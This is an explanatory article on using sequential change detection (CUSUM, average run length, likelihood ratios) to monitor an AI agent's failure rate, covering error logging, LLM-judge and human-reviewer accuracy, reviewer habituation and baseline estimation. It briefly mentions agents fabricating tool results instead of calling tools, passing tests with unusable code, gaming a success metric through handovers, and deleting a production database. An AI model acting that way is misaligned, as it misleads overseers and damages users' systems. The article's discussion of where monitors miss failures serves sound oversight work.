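# Sequential change detection for deciding when an AI agent's error rate has shifted

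## How a run of bad luck differs from a less reliable agent

Sequential change detection is a branch of statistics for noticing, from data that arrive one item at a time, that the process producing them has recently changed. The methods grew out of factory inspection, but they also apply to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools such as a browser or a database to carry out tasks, with a person approving few or none of the steps. An agent's supervisor sees a sequence of successes and failures, and has to decide whether the latest failures are chance variation at its usual error rate or a sign that it has become less reliable.

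Some failures are normal because an agent's performance varies between attempts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on every task of two benchmarks, one of general-assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another attempt, even though neither the agent nor the task had changed. Only small sources of chance remained, such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load.

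Suppose an agent fails 2% of its tasks when healthy and 10% when degraded. Under the strictest rule, a supervisor withdraws the agent's independence at its first error. A healthy agent has a 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, chance of failing at least once in 50 tasks, and its first failure comes after an average of 1/0.02 = 50 tasks. If the supervisor restores its independence each time, a healthy agent loses it about 20 times in every 1,000 tasks.

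The rule does react quickly. An agent with a 10% error rate produces its first failure after 10 tasks on average, and no rule that relies on failures alone can react sooner. Waiting for more failures reduces needless removals, but the two conditions remain hard to tell apart. In 50 tasks, a healthy agent fails at least three times about 8% of the time, and a degraded one fails at most twice about 11% of the time.

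### Basic terms

The vocabulary comes from industrial quality control and statistical change detection. The last column applies it to the agent above under the one-error rule.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error stream | The agent's task outcomes in order, with 0 for a success and 1 for a failure | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, … |
| Baseline rate (p0) | The failure rate while the agent works as it did when it received its autonomy | 2% |
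| Degraded rate (p1) | The higher failure rate that the monitor is meant to detect | 10% |
| Change point | The task at which the failure rate moves from p0 to a higher value | Unknown to the supervisor |
| False alarm | An alarm while the agent is still at its baseline rate | Any first error of a healthy agent |
| Average run length (ARL) | The mean number of tasks until an alarm; without further words, until a false alarm | 50 tasks |
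| Detection delay | The mean number of tasks between the change point and the alarm | About 10 tasks |
| Demotion | The agent's return to a mode in which a person approves its actions, for all tasks or for one kind | Follows every error |

The table numbers the change point by the first abnormal observation, whereas *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) uses the last normal one. Many authors also quote a false-alarm rate, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines as the reciprocal of the ARL, so an ARL of 50 tasks means a rate of one false alarm per 50 tasks, or 2%.

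The ARL is a mean, and individual run lengths vary widely around it, so it doesn't guarantee a period without false alarms. The one-error rule, with an ARL of 50 tasks, raises a false alarm within 50 tasks 64% of the time. Most charts in common use behave similarly. With an ARL of 1,000 tasks, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 is roughly 10%.

### Common causes and special causes

The supervisor needs to distinguish what quality control calls common-cause and special-cause variation. Common-cause variation comes from conditions always present in a process, and the Deming Institute's *Knowledge of Variation* treats it as the natural result of the system. Special-cause variation comes from something new. For an agent, the common causes include ambiguous instructions, websites that sometimes time out and the randomness of the model itself. The special causes are typically an update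 of the underlying model, an edit to the prompt or to the harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools), a changed tool or database, or the arrival of new kinds of task. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) gives a similar list of special causes.

A supervisor who confuses bad luck with a less reliable agent can make two opposite mistakes. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), which teaches control charts to hospital managers, describes them as treating a normal event as unique and dismissing a truly special one as normal. A supervisor makes the first mistake by demoting a healthy agent, or by rewriting its prompt after an ordinary error. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who popularised these ideas in industry, called adjustments like the prompt rewrite "tampering". Adjusting a stable process in response to its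 own noise tends to make the results worse, and each hasty prompt edit could itself shift the agent's error rate. A supervisor makes the second mistake by ignoring a real shift. If the error rate has risen from 2% to 10%, the agent will produce eight extra failures per 100 tasks on average.

A steady 2% failure rate due to common causes may still be far too high for an agent that issues refunds. The remedy is then to redesign the agent or narrow its duties, since there is no recent event to find and reverse. Some decisions do not have to wait for statistics. If the supervisor sees in the logs that a tool began returning dates in another format this morning, they have already found the special cause. The supervisor should also stop an agent that deletes a production database, whatever its average failure rate has been.

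A failure that looks like all the others is harder to interpret. Its transcript may show how the agent went wrong on that task, but only the error stream can show whether such failures have become more frequent. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes this as moving from the question "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?", and distinguishes a change of regime from an isolated error on the same grounds.

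The older quality-control school would have had reservations about assigning exact probabilities here. Walter Shewhart, who invented the control chart, and Deming held that special causes are unpredictable in both frequency and severity because they lie outside past experience. Deming also denied that a control chart is a hypothesis test. The simplest form of the later mathematical theory instead assumes that the failure rate jumps from one known value to another, here from 2% to 10%, so that one can calculate how a rule will perform. The calculations are only as good as that assumption, but they make it possible to compare rules on the same numbers.

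### Why repeating a significance test fails

A supervisor with some statistical training might use an ordinary significance test. The null hypothesis would be that the agent still fails 2% of its tasks. The p-value is the probability of at least as many failures as the agent has produced so far if the null hypothesis is true. At the usual 5% level, the supervisor concludes that the agent has got worse when the p-value is 5% or lower.

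That 5% is the risk of a wrong conclusion from one test on a number of tasks fixed in advance. A monitor repeats the test after every task, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. With a baseline error rate of 2%, the repeated test raises an alarm if the agent fails once in its first 2 tasks, twice in its first 18, three times in its first 41, and so on. About 14% of healthy agents would trigger an alarm within 100 tasks, nearly three times the nominal risk.

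The inflation is often worse than that. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014), a blog post, simulates a calculation that the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published in 1969. A fair coin supplies the data, and a test at the 5% level checks after every toss whether the coin is fair. Over 10,000 simulations, the test wrongly rejected the fair coin within 50 tosses in 17% of runs and within 150 tosses in 26%. (The agent's figure is lower partly because failures at 2% are so rare that the test is coarse, and a single look usually carries a risk well under 5%.)

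Checking the data less often reduces the risk of a false positive only somewhat. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts McPherson's finding that ten unadjusted looks at clinical trial data raise that risk from 5% to nearly 20%. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, found the same pattern in simulated surveys where respondents choose between pairs of political candidates. They ran a conventional test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, on data with no real effect. About 35% of the simulations produced a false positive at some point.

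Repeatedly testing an agent's error rate against a fixed p-value threshold raises the risk of a false positive to 100% if the sample can grow without limit. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) makes this point about the online experiments that companies run on their websites. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) says that someone who stops as soon as the p-value is low enough is "predestined to make a type-I error", that is, to reject a true null hypothesis. This happens because the gap between observed and expected failures, measured in standard deviations, keeps fluctuating for as long as the agent works. A theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm implies that this gap will eventually exceed any fixed limit, even if the agent's error rate has not changed.

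Statisticians can correct for repeated looks by using a stricter significance level at each one. In McPherson's example, a level of 1.07% at each of the ten looks brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to 5%. But they have to know the number of looks in advance, and an agent in service has no planned last task. Anytime-valid tests don't need that number. They hold the total risk below a chosen level however often anyone looks, and the version that Molitor and colleagues applied to the same simulations stayed under 5%.

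Even then, a test of the whole record has a second defect, because it is poorly suited to a change that happens partway through. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 tasks with the expected 20 failures, and its error rate then rises to 10%. By the usual normal approximation, the ordinary test needs about 95 more tasks before the total count becomes significant. If the rise comes after 10,000 tasks at the expected error rate, the test needs about 290. The earlier successes dilute the later failures, so the longer an agent has worked well, the longer its decline goes unnoticed. This is a problem because supervisors often watch an agent less closely when it has a long good record.

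### Speed of detection for a tolerated rate of false alarms

Monitors are therefore judged by how quickly they catch a real shift at a false alarm rate the supervisor will accept. A supervisor who accepts one needless investigation per 1,000 tasks sets the average run length (ARL) between false alarms at 1,000 tasks, then looks for the rule with the shortest detection delay among those that meet this requirement.

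Like the repeated test, a monitor of this kind will eventually raise a false alarm on a healthy agent, as will any rule that stays sensitive to changes indefinitely. But the supervisor can control how often this happens. If the monitor is set to raise a false alarm every 1,000 tasks on average, the supervisor can weigh the time those alarms take up against the extra failures that would occur before a slower monitor detected a change.

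Detecting a shift quickly conflicts with avoiding false alarms. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky write that the wish for speed makes one "trigger-happy", while too much effort to avoid false alarms leads to late detection. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see in a plot of the data. A CUSUM chart, which accumulates evidence of a shift, detects it 60 observations later when the alarm threshold is 2. Lowering the threshold to 1 would speed up detection, but on the same data the chart then raises a false alarm at observation 112.

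Detection delay also needs a convention, because it can depend on when the shift occurs and on the data that came before it. E. S. Page, the inventor of CUSUM, measured the delay for a change at the beginning, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on the work of the statistician Gary Lorden. Lorden later used the worst case over all change points and all preceding data. That is the safer figure to promise, although Xie and colleagues call it pessimistic, since an agent rarely degrades just when detection would be slowest.

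Shewhart proposed the control chart in a May 1924 memo at Bell Labs, where engineers wanted fewer failures in telephone equipment that was costly to dig up and repair. The chart plots a measurement over time between two limits, usually three standard deviations from the average, and a reading outside them is a reason to look for a special cause. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up evidence one observation at a time and stops once it is strong enough to choose between two hypotheses. Wald's test assumes that the same hypothesis holds from start to finish, so it does not allow for a change along the way. In 1954 Page addressed this with CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of evidence like Wald's but never lets it fall below zero, so that months of good work cannot offset a recent decline. Page arrived at CUSUM by heuristic reasoning, and Lorden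 later proved that when false alarms have to be very rare, no other rule achieves a substantially shorter worst-case delay in detecting a change.

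## Recording an agent's errors so that they can be monitored

CUSUM and the other monitors work on a stream of zeros and ones that records errors, but an agent's logs contain tool calls, messages and files. To convert the logs into this stream, someone has to decide what each entry in it stands for, what counts as a failure, who judges it, how many tasks to check and how long to wait for a verdict. A poor choice can make detection several times slower, whichever monitor is used.

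### The unit of work

Each entry in the log can record a single action (such as one tool call), a task, or a whole session with a user. Whichever unit is used, the supervisor has to log successes as well as failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that a count of incidents gives a rate only if someone also records the exposure, for example in tool calls or hours of work. Three failures in a week are a rate of 10% if the agent attempted 30 tasks, but 1% if it attempted 300.

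Single actions are a poor unit for recording errors because errors within a task are linked. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. One early error can make several later actions wrong, and a per-action record would count it several times. Recording every action also adds little information. If a task has ten actions that fail independently, and fails when any of them does, recording every action gives only about 5% more evidence of a rise in the task failure rate from 2% to 10% than recording the task once.

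Other failures only show up across several turns of a conversation. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a food-ordering agent in commercial use. A second language model, the "judge", scores the agent's conversations. In one scenario, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, then asks about its caffeine and strength, then says to confirm the order. Whether the agent places the right order depends on what it proposed three turns earlier. The judge was much better at catching faults within a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than faults that depend on earlier turns.

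Each entry should therefore cover enough work to contain evidence of a failure, which for most agents means one task. Using a longer unit gives fewer entries and changes the baseline failure rate. If a session contains five tasks and counts as failed when any of them fails, a 2% task failure rate becomes a 9.6% session failure rate.

### What counts as a failure

Pan and colleagues count both wrong results and unacceptable conduct, such as an unauthorised action or a privacy breach, as failures. They count it as a success when an agent notices that it lacks the information to finish and hands the task to a person. This is sensible, but an agent that handed over every task would have a perfect record, so the supervisor should count handovers separately.

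The definition of an error has a large effect on the measured rate. Gurram scored the same 306 runs of one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with two checks. A crude text comparison with a description of the task passed 63.4% of the runs, while a stricter program passed 5.6%. The program checked whether the agent had called the right tools with the right parameters, made the right changes and reported values that the tools had actually returned. A supervisor who switches checks partway through monitoring will create a jump in the error stream that has nothing to do with the agent.

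### Tests, people and language-model judges

Automatic tests are fast and consistent, and can cover every task, but they only check what someone thought to specify. In a study that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published in March 2026, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to code). The pull requests addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code by running tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that did not solve the problem or broke something else.

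The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and the newest models in the study dated from 2025, so the share may differ for current agents. But the gap is a problem for any error stream that relies on tests alone, because a coding agent could produce more and more unusable work while its recorded failure rate stays at 2%.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. In Gurram's study, three annotators agreed closely with one another but disagreed with the strict program on 18 runs. The correct tool outputs supported the program in 16 of these runs and the annotators in none. In eight of the runs, the agent had called no tool and had described a plausible result instead. The annotators had seen a description of each task but not the correct values, so a reviewer should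 have the tool outputs as well as the agent's answer.

A language-model judge costs less than a person and is more flexible than a fixed test, but its verdicts must be recorded to be useful for monitoring. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the ordering system's pass/fail output showed no failures. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. However, nobody had connected its scores to the pass/fail output, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed checks. A supervisor can check for this fault by submitting a known failure and seeing whether a 1 appears in the error stream.

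### Checking only some of the tasks

Human review is expensive, so a supervisor may check only a random sample of tasks. If the supervisor checks a fraction f of them, a rule that needs n checked tasks to detect a shift will take n/f tasks on average. Under the one-error rule, a supervisor who checks one task in five detects a degraded agent after 50 tasks on average instead of 10, and the agent has failed about five times by then. False alarms become rarer by the same factor, one per 250 tasks instead of one per 50, so the supervisor can choose a more sensitive threshold to offset part of the added delay.

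*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) proposes checking more often when recent results look bad. Its method, DE-CuSum, keeps a running sum that falls with each success and rises with each failure. When a success takes the sum below zero, the supervisor stops checking tasks until the sum, rising at a fixed rate, returns to zero.

Suppose the supervisor can check only about a quarter of a healthy agent's tasks. With the usual weights for a rise in the error rate from 2% to 10%, they would skip five tasks after each success in quiet periods. After a failure, they would check every task until about 19 successes had cancelled it out. If the agent gets worse, finding the first failure takes about 55 tasks on average, compared with 40 when a random quarter is checked. But the supervisor then checks every task for a while, whereas random sampling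 would still miss three failures in four.

In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations, DE-CuSum detected shifts much sooner than random sampling with the same number of checks, and checking only half the observations added little delay. Xie and colleagues report that a related method came within 10% of the delay of full checking with less than half the observations. These results are for normally distributed measurements, and the gain may differ for an agent whose rare failures carry most of the information. DE-CuSum also needs each verdict before it can decide whether to check the next observation, which is often impossible when people do the labelling.

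### Late labels

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. A wait like this adds a fixed amount to the detection delay. An agent that completes 20 tasks an hour would finish 270 tasks in 13.5 hours. If its failure rate had just risen to 10%, about 27 of those tasks would fail before the supervisor saw the first verdict on work done after the change.

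Some failures also take longer to discover than others. A crash is obvious immediately, whereas a wrong refund may go unnoticed until the customer complains weeks later. If the supervisor records a success whenever nobody has complained yet, recent results will look better than they are. The supervisor can avoid this by waiting the same length of time after every task before recording its outcome. A longer wait catches more failures, but all of it adds to the detection delay.

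### What labelling errors cost

A judge's accuracy has two parts. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good work that it wrongly flags. If the agent's true failure rate is p, then

observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a judge with a sensitivity of 54.8% and a false-positive rate of 5.2%. With this judge, a healthy agent that fails 2% of its tasks appears to fail 0.548 × 0.02 + 0.052 × 0.98 = 6.2% of them, and a degraded agent that fails 10% appears to fail 10.2%. The fivefold rise in the error rate therefore looks like a rise of about 64%, and more than 80% of the flags on the healthy agent are false.

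To see how much this slows detection, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average evidence, in log-likelihood units, that one outcome gives for one failure rate against another. For a rise from rate a to rate b, each outcome after the change contributes on average

KL = b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

With correct labels, the KL divergence is 0.10 × ln 5 + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.98), or about 0.084 per task. With the judge's labels, it is about 0.0115. When false alarms are rare, the detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to the KL divergence, so the supervisor needs about seven times as many tasks to detect the change with the judge's labels. The table shows how much each kind of labelling error contributes.

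| Labels | Observed rate, healthy | Observed rate, degraded | Evidence per task | Tasks needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 10% | 0.084 | 1 |
| Catch 54.8% of failures, no false flags | 1.1% | 5.5% | 0.045 | 1.9 |
| Catch every failure, wrongly flag 5.2% | 7.1% | 14.7% | 0.034 | 2.5 |
| Catch 54.8%, wrongly flag 5.2% (the judge) | 6.2% | 10.2% | 0.0115 | 7.3 |
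| Catch every failure, wrongly flag 32% | 33.4% | 38.8% | 0.0065 | 13 |

Wrongly flagging one good task in 20 does more harm than missing almost half the failures, because a healthy agent has 49 successes for every failure. The last row treats the 32% of previously merged changes that the METR maintainers rejected as false positives, and assumes that the maintainers miss no failures. On those assumptions, asking "would I merge this?" slows detection even more than the judge does. A narrower question might suit a monitor better, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the same changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

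An accurate reviewer who checks one task in seven at random supplies about as much evidence as this judge does by checking every task. The reviewer can also check only the tasks that the judge flags, which are 6.2% of the total while the agent is healthy, and remove the false flags. The supervisor then needs 1.9 times as many tasks as with correct labels, compared with 7.3 times as many with the judge alone.

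The supervisor can also estimate the true failure rate by solving the equation for p:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction removes a bias whose direction depends on the failure rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates. The judge in the example overstates failure rates below about 10.3% and understates higher ones, so its estimate of the degraded rate is nearly right while its estimate of the healthy rate is three times too high.

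The correction can't restore the lost evidence. Here the denominator is 0.496, so the correction roughly doubles the chance fluctuations along with the signal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, and that estimating the judge's accuracy requires tasks with human labels. Zhang and colleagues found that the correction could not recover the true rate for the ordering agent, whose pass/fail output contained no failures.

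A monitor doesn't need the correction if it treats 6.2% as the baseline rate and 10.2% as the degraded rate, but this only works while the judge stays the same. If an update raises the judge's false-positive rate from 5.2% to 9.2%, a healthy agent will look almost exactly like a degraded one. The supervisor should therefore rerun the judge on a fixed set of tasks with known outcomes after every update.

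### Corrections by a human reviewer

Where a person already reviews the agent's work, their corrections provide labels without extra work. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose making an agent's autonomy depend partly on its correction rate, the share of its recent outputs that a person corrected. They acknowledge that a low rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. If an agent's failure rate rises from 2% to 10% while the reviewer goes from catching every failure to catching one in five, the correction rate stays at 2%.

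Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' pull requests in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on the code became 22% less frequent between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' changes had not become smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habit is a likelier explanation than improvement in the agents, but they did not measure code quality directly and could not rule out improvement.

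Errors are also harder for reviewers to notice when an agent makes few of them, because people tend to overlook rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets in images. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

One remedy is to plant known errors in the agent's output, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The share that the reviewer catches estimates their sensitivity. If they catch 30 out of 50, their sensitivity is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points, and a correction rate of 2% suggests a true failure rate of about 3.3%. The supervisor has to keep planted errors out of the error stream and remove any that the reviewer misses before they do harm.

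Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Airports use software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of the real targets when the experimenters added displays with planted targets and gave feedback on them. A later experiment with two kinds of target showed that the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. A supervisor who plants only wrong dates may therefore do little to help reviewers catch wrong amounts.

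Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms from planted targets. But in a small experiment with simulated tumours, Chen and Howe (2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*) found that planted targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, compared with having two people read each image. If reviewers of an agent react the same way, a healthy agent's correction rate will rise when planting begins, and the supervisor will need a new baseline.

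A second review of a random sample can also reveal missed failures, if the sample includes work the first reviewer approved. The second reviewer should not know the first verdict, since it could influence their own. Even then, both reviewers may miss the same failures. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which one searcher tended to miss the targets the other had missed, so agreement between two reviewers can make both look more accurate than they are.

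Warning signs that are easier to track include review times that fall while approval rates hold steady, and reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking both, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to improve the measurements. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and re-examining long runs of approvals.

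### Severe errors and other details to log

An error stream records a misspelt name and a deleted database as the same value, 1. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) argue that averages mostly reflect frequent, easy cases and hide the rare failures that matter most. They sort failures into four levels of severity, from catastrophic to negligible, and give each level its own response.

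Suppose the rate of severe errors rises from one in 10,000 tasks to one in 1,000. The overall failure rate rises only from 2% to 2.09%, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. A separate record of severe errors gives nearly 70 times as much evidence of the change per task. But even at the higher rate, severe errors are so rare that the supervisor should investigate each one without waiting for a pattern, while still recording it as a 1 in the ordinary error stream.

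Each entry should also include the time, the kind of task, the source of the label and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Pan and colleagues want every change to these components recorded, because evidence about the old configuration may not hold for the new one. These details also help the supervisor find the cause of an alarm.

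## Choosing the baseline and weighing each success and failure

Most of these monitors compare two failure rates, 2% and 10% in the running example. The supervisor has to estimate the first from the agent's record and choose the second. The two rates determine how much each success and failure should count.

### Estimating the baseline rate

The baseline usually comes from a trial period, in which the agent does real work and a person checks every result. The trial should use the same kinds of task, the same version of the agent and the same source of labels as the later monitoring. For example, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tracked babies born in poor condition in 2005 against a baseline from deliveries between 2001 and 2004, with first-time mothers separate from the rest. The baseline period should stay fixed, because if the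 supervisor kept recalculating the baseline from all tasks to date, a slow decline would become part of it.

An agent that completes its trial without a failure probably still has a failure rate above zero. If it fails a share p of its tasks, it completes n tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest p for which this probability is at least 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small drug trials. For more than about 30 tasks, it is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A run of 50 tasks without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and a run of 150 with up to about 2%.

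Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients were unharmed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that the reader should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If the person checking the agent catches only half of its failures, 50 tasks without a recorded failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

A supervisor shouldn't require a perfect trial either. An agent with a 2% failure rate has only a 5% chance of completing 149 tasks without a failure, so this requirement would reject nearly every agent as good as the one in the example.

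Extending a trial after a failure makes a false pass more likely if the test uses ordinary confidence limits, just as repeatedly checking a significance test makes a false positive more likely. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies that learned by trial and error, needs about 45 failure-free runs to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. It recommends adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. One failure raises the requirement to 77 runs, and two raise it to 105. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass at one of these three points about 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a single check. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to evaluate language models, states that reliable early stopping "requires a valid sequential rule".

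Now suppose the trial had a fixed length of 500 tasks and the agent failed 10 of them. The estimate is 2%, but chance could have produced 10 failures at other rates too. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of trials. The Wilson interval is

(r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where r is the observed failure rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96. For 10 failures in 500 tasks, it runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%.

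The simpler textbook interval, r ± z √(r(1 − r)/n), gives 0.8% to 3.2%. It behaves erratically when the rate is close to 0 or 1, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). After a trial with no failures, its width is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found these problems in small evaluations of language models and recommends a Wilson or Bayesian interval. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, doesn't help after a trial with no failures, because every resample has none either. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations of fewer than 100 items.

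Estimating a failure rate near 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 tasks. The estimate is also likely to be too low if the supervisor grants autonomy only after a good trial. For example, if the supervisor allows at most 10 failures in 500 tasks, an agent with a true failure rate of 3% has about an 11% chance of passing with an estimated rate of 2% or less, and agents that fail more than 10 tasks never reach the monitoring stage. Some monitors avoid the problem by not requiring a known baseline.

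### Choosing the degraded rate

The degraded rate should be the smallest failure rate at which the supervisor would want to take away the agent's autonomy. The supervisor should choose it by weighing the time spent on approvals against the harm from failures, rather than by forecasting how badly the agent might deteriorate. Suppose a person takes six minutes to approve a task and an hour to fix a failure that gets through. If the person would catch every failure, approval saves time once the agent fails more than 6/60 = 10% of its tasks. If the person would catch only 60% of failures, this break-even rate rises to about 17%. It is lower if a failure does more harm than the loss of an hour's work.

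Hospitals choose the rate in a similar way when they monitor surgeons. In *What is the best method to monitor surgical performance?*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) choose the size of the change they want to detect quickly, and describe a doubling of the odds of death as a common choice. Sibanda and Sibanda aimed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a baby being born in poor condition.

The monitor still works if the actual rise differs from the chosen one, but it is no longer the fastest possible. *CGR-CUSUM*, a paper on hip implant failures, notes that specifying the wrong increase can delay detection. The loss may be small. Steiner and Woodall simulated a surgeon whose mortality rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after 100 patients. After another 100 patients, a chart designed for a rise to about 18% was above its limit in 12% of runs. A chart designed for 12.5% would have raised a signal in 15% of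 them, so the rise was hard to detect either way.

Small rises in the failure rate produce little evidence in the error stream, even if a supervisor chooses a very low degraded rate to be safe. A rise from 2% to 2.5% gives about 1/140 as much evidence per task as a rise from 2% to 10%.

### The weight of one outcome

The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability at the degraded rate divided by its probability at the baseline rate. In the example,

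failure: 0.10 / 0.02 = 5

success: 0.90 / 0.98 ≈ 0.918.

A failure is five times as probable if the agent has degraded, while a success is slightly less probable. The ratios for successive tasks multiply, provided that the outcomes are independent once the failure rate is known. It is easier to add their logarithms, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the same two weights for monitoring surgeons:

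failure: ln(p1/p0) = ln 5 ≈ +1.609

success: ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) = ln(0.90/0.98) ≈ −0.085.

Since 1.609/0.085 is about 19, about 19 successes cancel one failure. Failures count for more because they are rare in a healthy agent, while healthy and degraded agents both usually succeed.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) uses a bet to explain why to choose these weights over, say, three points for a failure and one for a success. A gambler who doubts that the agent is healthy stakes all their money on each task, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were 2%. With the likelihood ratio as the payoff, a failure multiplies the money by 5 and a success by 0.918. If the agent is healthy, the average factor is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the agent fails 10% of its tasks, no other way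 of betting makes the money grow faster in the long run. The gambler's total is the likelihood ratio for all the tasks so far, and a large total is evidence that the agent isn't healthy.

The weights depend on the degraded rate the supervisor chose. The last column of the table gives the failure rate at which the weights of successes and failures cancel out on average.

| Degraded rate (baseline 2%) | A failure multiplies the odds by | A success multiplies the odds by | Successes that cancel one failure | Rate at which they balance |
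|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 | 0.980 | 34 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.918 | 19 | 5.0% |
| 20% | 10 | 0.816 | 11 | 8.1% |

If the agent's failure rate doubles to 4%, a supervisor who has chosen 10% as the degraded rate will therefore see the evidence move towards "healthy" on average. This is reasonable if 4% is tolerable, but otherwise the supervisor has set the degraded rate too high.

### What a single mistake shows

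The supervisor needs a starting probability to turn the weights into a probability that the agent has degraded. Odds are convenient because the likelihood ratio multiplies them directly. Suppose the supervisor starts with a 1% chance that the agent has degraded, or odds of 1 to 99. One failure multiplies the odds by 5, making them 5 to 99, or a probability of about 4.8%.

| Failures in a row | Odds of degradation | Probability |
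|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% |

After a single mistake, this agent is still about 95% likely to be healthy. The mistake makes degradation about five times as probable as before, but that isn't enough to act on unless the failure was serious. A second failure immediately afterward justifies a closer look. After three failures in a row, degradation is more likely than not.

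Each success between failures lowers the odds. Three failures in 60 tasks multiply the odds by 5³ × 0.918^57, or about 0.97, so the supervisor's odds barely change.

The starting odds matter as much as the failures. If the provider has just replaced the underlying model, and the supervisor thinks that one update in five makes the agent this much worse, the odds start at 1 to 4. A single failure then raises the probability to 56%, which took three failures in a row for the agent that nobody had changed. Supervisors who disagree about the starting odds can still agree that each failure multiplies them by 5.

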